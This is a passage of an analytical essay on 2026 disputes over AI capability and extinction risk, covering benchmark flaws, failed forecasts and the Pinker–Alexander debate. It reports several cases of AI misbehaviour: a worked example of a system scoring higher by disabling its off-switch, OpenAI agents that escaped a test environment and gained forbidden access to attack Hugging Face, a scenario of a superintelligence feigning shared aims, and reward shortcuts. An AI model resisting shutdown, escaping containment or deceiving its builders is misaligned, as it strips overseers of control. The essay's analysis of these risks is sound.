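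The leaderboard also shows the risk of reading too much into any one test. In November a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games, so its skill at solving puzzles did not make it good at the exploration the games require.

### Do critics move the goalposts?

Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines acquire an ability people thought was uniquely human, people dismiss it as merely mechanical. A friend of a Scientific American writer said that anyone from 1995 who saw today's AI would call its intelligence humanlike. On this view, critics can never be proved wrong, because they choose a new test each time a machine passes the old one.

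Marcus denied moving the goalposts. He said they were all in *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis, which went to press before the two had heard of GPT-2. They wanted a machine with a reliable grasp of time, space and cause, and individual tests were only a quick way to check for one. Pinker argued more generally that researchers testing a hypothesis about the mind should keep devising more sensitive tests and need not stake everything on one.

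Alexander's own example supports the critics. ELIZA would greet you again if you said "Hello" an hour into a conversation. A programmer could fix that in an afternoon, and a critic who still said that ELIZA had no real intelligence would be right. Passing a test is only a sign of an ability, and if a machine can pass without having the ability, the test should be replaced. Chess was a poor sign of general intelligence, since Deep Blue could play it but could do nothing else.

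But a critic who says that failing a test shows a lack of understanding can't also say that passing it would have shown nothing. Marcus used the trophies as evidence against GPT-2, so GPT-4's correct answers must be at least some evidence in that model's favor. He has accepted this more readily than many critics. He agreed to bets, and in 2022 he promised to post a video admitting that he was wrong if a merely bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films and explain them.

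Machines tend to do badly on new tests at first because the designers look for tasks machines can't yet do. As long as any such tasks exist, someone can build a test on which people score 100% and machines score almost nothing. The time machines take to do well on a test is more informative than their first scores. They took years on ARC-AGI-1 and about six months on ARC-AGI-3.

People who sell AI also change the standard for AGI, usually to one that is easier to meet. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had already arrived. His standard was an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app which then "kind of dies away". He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. The definition has commercial consequences because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether OpenAI has reached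 AGI. Under a contract the companies revised in October 2025, an independent panel of experts must confirm any announcement that it has.

### Leaked answers and broken tests

Critics have a stronger complaint, which is that language models may have already seen the answers to benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI systems. The models learn from much of the public internet, where those answers may appear. Landgrebe and Smith mention one study in which commercial models could fill in a wrong option that researchers had hidden from a multiple-choice question. Knowing the subject wouldn't tell a model which wrong answers the examiner had chosen, so the models had probably seen the question before.

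Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which gives a model real problems from open-source software projects and runs each project's own tests on the solution. The best models scored about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected solutions that worked. The audit also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

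Memorized solutions raise a model's score, while tests that reject working code lower it. The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, where one would expect to find broken tests, so it doesn't mean that most of the benchmark was faulty. When SWE-bench Pro, a replacement built partly from private code, came out, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the old benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the new tasks were also longer and harder, so leaked answers explain only part of the drop.

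Companies can also improve their scores by choosing what to publish. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, researchers found that some companies had privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. Even if ten versions are equally good, their scores will vary by chance, so the highest score will overstate how good the model is.

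Open problems avoid most of these faults. Nobody could have leaked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, because none existed, and confident prose does not affect whether a proof checker accepts a proof. But the results have a selection problem, because companies publicize the problems their models solve more than the ones they fail to solve. The results are therefore excellent evidence of what AI can do at its best, but poor evidence of how often it succeeds. They also come from a field where a machine can check its own work, which is seldom possible in management or nursing.

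### AI at ordinary work

Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes the mixed success of AI agents outside mathematics. In 2025 OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search company, launched web browsers that could act for their users, but both have had trouble attracting users. OpenAI also tested a checkout service with Walmart, with disappointing results. Walmart did better with its own app's chatbot, which about half of the app's users have tried. Agents have been far more successful at research and coding.

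Landgrebe and Smith are unimpressed even by the code that language models write. They say it contains many errors and ignores how the rest of a system is built, which raises maintenance costs and too often causes outages. But they concede in a footnote that the models are very effective at software engineering if people carefully review their output. A tool that needs this much review cannot yet replace the people who review its work, though many junior programmers also need their code reviewed.

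Some people who build the models also admit that the models' abilities are uneven. R&D World quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the best ones can solve complex mathematical problems but still struggle with "some very dumb problems". Marcus correctly predicted that the models would remain unreliable, but he did not predict that they would achieve so much anyway.

### Forecasts that came too early

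Critics were not the only people to get things wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, most of them optimistic about AI's abilities. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
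- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- the forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- the forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

The site picks the loudest predictions, so their success rate of one in five is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general. The misses also differ in size. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, so within his own company Amodei was wrong by months at most. Hinton was wrong by years, and radiologists do much more than read scans.

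The most detailed forecast from people worried about AI was *AI 2027*, a scenario that five researchers at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In it, AI surpasses people at a wide range of mental work in 2027. Observer reports that the researchers graded their predictions in February 2026 and found that progress had been about two thirds as fast as they expected. They moved their forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032.

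Forecasts have since begun to move the other way. In October 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his weekly roundup *AI #190* that people's estimates of when AI would start improving itself kept getting earlier and were moving into 2027.

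## If machines can do the work, what do doomers and critics still disagree about?

In September 2026, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned on X that many AI developers seriously think their work could wipe out humanity by about 2030. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Some critics answered that no machine could ever be that capable, but many now accepted that AI was powerful and rejected these warnings for other reasons. Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, who had already disagreed about language models in 2022, had the most detailed argument of this kind that autumn.

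### Pinker and Alexander

On September 20 Alexander told Pinker that he had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport that rewards put-downs. He praised Alexander and apologized for any offense, but stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximizer.

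Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. He favors careful safety engineering, with independent oversight and human control, and thinks talk of doomsday hinders it.

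His tone had been harsher three years earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him calling discussions of the threat "unmoored" from psychology, the history of technology and "real AI". He complained that doomers start with a couple of assumptions and keep adding dubious ones. That complaint still applies despite his concession, because better language models make only the first step of Carlsmith's argument more likely.

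Alexander soon replied with an open letter of his own, which answered Pinker's arguments and then called his conduct dishonorable. Pinker's much longer response, on November 23, opens with one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped to write. In that ending, a superintelligence pretends to share human aims, cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 because people are in its way. Pinker points out that 2027, the scenario's most likely year, was then about six weeks away. In the scenario, though, 2027 is the year AI overtakes people, and the killing comes three years later.

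Alexander and Pinker agree about more than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, notes that both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. They differ on how far to go. Alexander wants limits on computing power, and would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if researchers cannot find a way to make AI pursue the aims people intend. Pinker calls numerical estimates of the chance of extinction "moods with decimal points", while Alexander puts that chance at between one in five and one in three, depending on the essay.

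### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Pinker's first argument, which Alexander quotes in full, is that doomers treat intelligence as a quantity of power that they extrapolate from animals to dull people, clever people, AI and finally an all-knowing superintelligence. Pinker thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that however clever it is, it has to learn about the world by observation and experiment.

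Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He accepts that progress will level off one day. But nobody has given a good reason why it should level off just below human level, and critics expected it to level off at GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. It is sensible to start by assuming that progress won't stop just below human level, though this assumption doesn't help predict how far above that level it might stop.

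He also argued that intelligence behaves like a single quantity in practice. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Alexander cites studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he relies on the study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. A simple version of such an analysis treats each score as a sum:

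score = average on that test + (weight of the test × the model's *g*) + remainder

The analysis finds the values of *g* and the weights that leave the smallest remainders. If the 80% applied equally to every test, *g* would have a correlation of √0.8 ≈ 0.89 with each one. Suppose that models' scores on some test typically fall about 20 points from the average. Someone who knew a model's *g* could then predict its score with a typical error of

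√0.2 × 20 ≈ 9 points

That is a strong pattern, but it has at least four limits.

- **A shared cause can produce it.** In a group ranging from toddlers to teenagers, the taller children know more words, because height and vocabulary both increase with age. AI companies likewise make each generation of models larger and train it on more data, so all the scores rise together even if the abilities are separate. Alexander largely accepts this explanation. It does his case little harm, since the abilities will go on rising together for as long as companies keep scaling.
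- **It covers only what benchmarks measure.** Nearly all of them consist of tasks that a computer can mark. Running a company or winning a war is not on the list.
- **The other 20% can matter a great deal.** The small model Inkling 2, for instance, was very good at Chollet's puzzles and hopeless at his games.
- **It compares models with one another.** A factor that ranks models does not say where people belong on the same scale, because people have different strengths.

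The commentator Richard Hanania suggested to Pinker that long arguments about *g* had primed people to see intelligence as something real that lies on one linear scale across species and machines. The fourth limit is a good reason to be wary of moving from *g* to such a scale.

Alexander also uses the 2017 parody "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, to argue that words like "big" and "smart" are vague in close cases but perfectly clear in extreme ones. The parody mocks the claim that intelligence is too complicated for machines to have more of it than humans by making the same claim about size. A snake may be many feet long but only inches high, and a black hole may be enormously massive but tiny, so it would supposedly be naive to call a machine "bigger" than a human, even though a cruise ship obviously is.

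*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, by Mike Brock in Notes from the Circus, has a better target than Alexander. It quotes Sam Altman's remark that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On that formula, going from $1 million to $10 million adds as much intelligence as going from $10 million to $100 million. Brock objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in equal steps. He makes the same complaint about the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a smart high schooler, as though school grades marked equal steps in intelligence.

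Brock is right about Altman's formula, but Alexander's argument doesn't need equal steps. A cruise ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is bigger however one combines those measurements. In the same way, if a machine's ability aᵢ is greater than a person's ability bᵢ at every task i, then

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … > w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

for any positive weights. Pinker could reject the whole idea of general intelligence and still have to worry about a machine like that.

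Unlike cruise ships, today's models still fail at some easy things. Alexander admits that their abilities are uneven, but he expects that if they keep improving, they will eventually surpass people even at the tasks the models do worst. That is plausible for work on a computer, where progress has been very fast, but less certain for work that requires a body or years of dealing with the same people.

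Pinker's remark about observation and experiment would hold even if intelligence were a single quantity. A brilliant machine cannot work out just by thinking what side effects a new drug will have over five years, so science would still take time. But the remark is less reassuring about hacking or persuasion, where a machine can try something, see the result within seconds and try again.

### Would a very intelligent machine seek power?

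Pinker's other main objection is that doomers confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. He argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that the two go together in people because both evolved in a competitive species, and that engineers who build intelligent machines don't need to add that drive. In the 2022 debate he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination".

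Readers of the Alignment Forum post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* were dismayed that Pinker had argued about this for years without addressing "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with almost any objective. The journalist Clark points out in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that this applies to any competent machine with a goal, even if it has no desire for domination.

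Suppose a system scores 100 points for finishing a job and would succeed 90% of the time if left alone, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first.

- If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 points.
- If it disables the switch, it can expect 0.9 × 100 = 90 points.

So the system scores higher by disabling the switch, unless doing so loses it more than 18 points. This result doesn't depend on ambition, which is a good answer to Pinker's "lust". But doomers have to assume a lot to reach it. The system must pursue only its score, treat the switch as one of the things it can act on, and face no large penalty for touching it. Engineers can try to train in such a penalty, but nobody knows whether it would still work in a situation unlike any in training.

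Pinker also argued in 2018 that a machine clever enough to take over the world would not misunderstand a request for paperclips. Language models have made this look right, since they usually understand what people mean even when people say it badly. But understanding what someone wants does not guarantee acting on it, as con artists show. Robbins reports that Alexander fears a machine may end up with goals its builders never intended, because it draws the wrong lesson from its training or finds a shortcut to its rewards.

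The escape of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face is modest evidence for this. In his interview with Jerry Kaplan, Mounk explains that developers had given the agents problems to solve in a closed environment, and that the agents broke out to look for solutions on the internet. They acquired access they were not supposed to have because it helped them do well on a test. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) replies that such systems are still under human control, and that their handlers encouraged the behavior and then looked away. That may settle who deserves the blame, but it doesn't show that the handlers were in control, since they had meant to keep the agents inside. Still, the agents were cheating on a test, which is far from having a lasting plan to rule.

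### Is intelligence enough to gain power?

A machine that sought power might not get it. In 2015 Nick Bostrom compared humanity's future to that of gorillas, whose fate depends on humans. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects that this comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without explaining which abilities would put us in the gorillas' position, or how those abilities would give a machine power over people who resist.

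The podcaster Dwarkesh argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power comes mainly from authority and trust, which lead large numbers of people to cooperate. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, as it is commonly defined, then Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. If it means skill at abstract reasoning, the people best at it are not in charge. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, though his country, which had many people like him, built an empire.

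One reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can strongly influence power even if other things do too. A more worrying reply was that a single AI is already something like a group, because it can copy itself and share what it has learned. Dwarkesh himself expects automated companies to beat everyone else through ordinary capitalist competition, so people could lose power without any plot against them.

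Pinker and Alexander disagree about much the same thing. According to Robbins, Pinker regards the machines' dependence on chips and electricity as a safeguard, because people make both. Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves. Pinker's safeguard is real today, but it would disappear if companies automated the chip factories and power stations, which they have a commercial reason to try.

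The best evidence on Pinker's side comes from RAND, where Michael Vermeer and colleagues studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times, they found that all three would require human action and that anyone attempting it would face significant constraints, although they could not rule extinction out. This is a good reason to think killing everyone is hard. It is less relevant to Carlsmith's conclusion, which also covers a permanent loss of power that most people survive.

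### Who should be believed?

Vermeer also objects to the percentages, saying that predictions of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" than as forecasts because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* asks where the figures come from, and describes colleagues at AI companies comparing their odds as if they were personality types. It adds that most of these colleagues know very little about the fields that any means of extinction would have to come from.

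These are fair criticisms of the numbers' precision. But someone who calls extinction preposterous is also estimating its probability, and that very low estimate rests on untestable assumptions too.

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defends Coxon against false stories about his career, including the claim that he was an entry-level employee. Marcus points out that Coxon spent about three years at the two companies, which makes him a good witness to what people there think. But Marcus considers him much less qualified to speak about some of his other claims, and thinks he exaggerates what AI will do soon.

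The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, thinks the argument over percentages misses the point. He blames journalists for assuming that the technology's makers know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Emily Bender, of the octopus story, complained to Ball about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Doomers and enthusiasts from the industry get a respectful hearing, while editors put other voices in a "sceptics box" or leave them out.

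Estimates of the risk depend heavily on which experts are asked. In the 2022 study mentioned earlier, AI specialists thought extinction about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. Knowing how to train a model helps a person judge how capable models will become, but it helps less in judging how governments would react or how hard it is to make a virus that kills everyone.

Ball and others also ask who benefits from the story of doom. Ball thinks companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are dangerous because they are so brilliant. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* argues that alarmed insiders mostly want the public to accept AI as inevitable, so that people ask how to develop it rather than whether to. It notes that nearly all of these insiders keep their jobs. Jack Stilgoe, a policy scholar whom Ball quotes, warns that basing rules on "a future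 fantasy" means losing sight of who has power now.

Insiders' motives matter when the only evidence for a claim is that insiders believe it, but motives cannot show that the claim is false. Bostrom had no AI product to sell in 2014, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, which would ruin the companies that supposedly benefit from their warnings. Talking Points Memo is scornful of the percentages, but it also argues that left-leaning critics dismiss the insiders too quickly because the cynical explanation suits what they already believe.

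Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence both for readers who think it sincere and for those who think it an advertisement, because a prospectus lists every danger that shareholders might later sue over.

### AI as a normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most developed alternative to the doomers' picture. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI and that it will change society over decades. The word doesn't imply that the effects will be minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

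Their main reason is that an invention has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Researchers improve a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organizations learn to use those products. The last stage is usually the slowest. When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little. Large gains came only after they had redesigned their buildings and working methods to suit small motors on individual machines, which took decades.

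Narayanan and Kapoor also separate what a system can do from the power people give it. Companies can limit an AI system's access, monitor it, audit it and build in ways to stop it, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather help society withstand accidents and attacks than restrict AI to a few trusted companies, which would concentrate power.

The slow and uneven success of AI agents in shopping and web browsing fits this view well. The fast adoption of AI by programmers fits it less well, though programmers can test an answer at once and need little permission. A harder problem for the view is that a dangerous system can do harm before anyone adopts it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so from their developer's own test environment, before the slow stage had begun. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was a failure of ordinary security,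 which ordinary security measures can fix. That reply works for systems about as capable as today's, but a doomer will doubt that the same defenses would hold against a system much better at finding flaws than the people who built the defenses.

Kaplan has a high opinion of the machines, but he tells Mounk that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" that comes mainly from films and novels, unlike biological warfare or nuclear war. Fiction may well explain why the idea is familiar, but that doesn't make it impossible, since people wrote about journeys to the Moon for centuries before anyone went. Mounk also mentions the odd possibility that models trained on stories about rebellious machines may learn from them how a machine is supposed to behave.

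### Do some critics still deny that machines think?

Many critics still deny that a machine could have a mind. Defector's writer assures readers that "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity", and ridicules the hope that a large enough "vocabulary database" could turn into a mind. The novelist in Robbins's satire similarly argues that the machine cannot form concepts because it perceives nothing. Neither explains how a vocabulary database could break into another company's computers. Like Searle, they may be right that machines lack minds, but that would not protect people from what machines can do.

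The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a more careful complaint in a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times. She describes the field as full of "misleading anthropomorphic metaphors" and objects to people glibly applying words such as "thinking" and "understanding" to very unhuman processing. Such words can lead people to expect a model to have other traits that usually come with human thought, including ambition. Her warning therefore supports Pinker on the drive to dominate, but it gives no reason to lower estimates of what the machines can do.

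Ball applies a related criticism to AGI itself. When he asks whether such a machine would have empathy or emotional intelligence, AGI's supporters tend to say that those don't count. He concludes that AGI is a "grab-bag" of measurable, commercially useful abilities, and that it is meaningless as a description of human intelligence. He has a good case against the name, but a machine capable of research, engineering, strategy and persuasion would be enough for the argument about risk.

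### Is it really a dispute about history?

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) propose that these disagreements are more about how technology develops over time than about the machines. They divide people into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Fisher and Severini identify three questions that divide the camps: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows in the long run.

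The history of forecasts of accelerating progress is a useful warning about trends. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the repeated doubling of coal production. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In Kurzweil's more sophisticated version, each technology levels off but is replaced by one that improves faster, so the overall curve keeps rising. Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that he was surer of the outcome than of the processes that would lead to it.

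The theory also fits some skeptics. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues from a long record of failed warnings about nuclear war, pollution and resource exhaustion, overpopulation, and global warming. Since none of these has destroyed civilization, the article looks for a common pattern behind the fears, though it admits that each prediction still needs to be judged on its own merits.

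The record proves less than it seems to. A crude rule, due to the mathematician Laplace, estimates the chance of something that has failed to happen n times in a row as

1 / (n + 2)

Palladium's four examples give 1/6, or about 17%, which is close to Alexander's lower estimate. Getting down to 1% would take 98 failed warnings, and somebody would have to decide which warnings were similar enough to count. Several of the dangers on the list still exist, and if one of them had destroyed civilization, nobody could have compiled the list.

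Fisher and Severini's account works less well for people who changed their minds. Fisher and Severini cite Hinton's remark that his worry about extinction comes from being "mildly depressed" as a sign that temperament matters, and it probably does. But Hinton revised his dates after seeing what language models could do, and he gave technical reasons. Pinker's concession also followed the models' performance and did not require a new theory of history.

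Fisher and Severini deliberately leave aside whether AGI would help or harm people, so their theory also doesn't cover most of what Pinker and Alexander now argue about. Alexander's belief that progress will continue past the human level concerns the path of technology, and it fits their theory. Whether training produces systems that resist being switched off is a question about particular machines, which researchers can at least begin to answer by experiment.

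Their point about competition fits 2026 better. People who believe that AGI is certain to come have a strong reason to build it before their rivals do, which helps make the belief true. IT之家 notes the irony that many of those driving the race to release AI products come from circles that had long warned about the danger.
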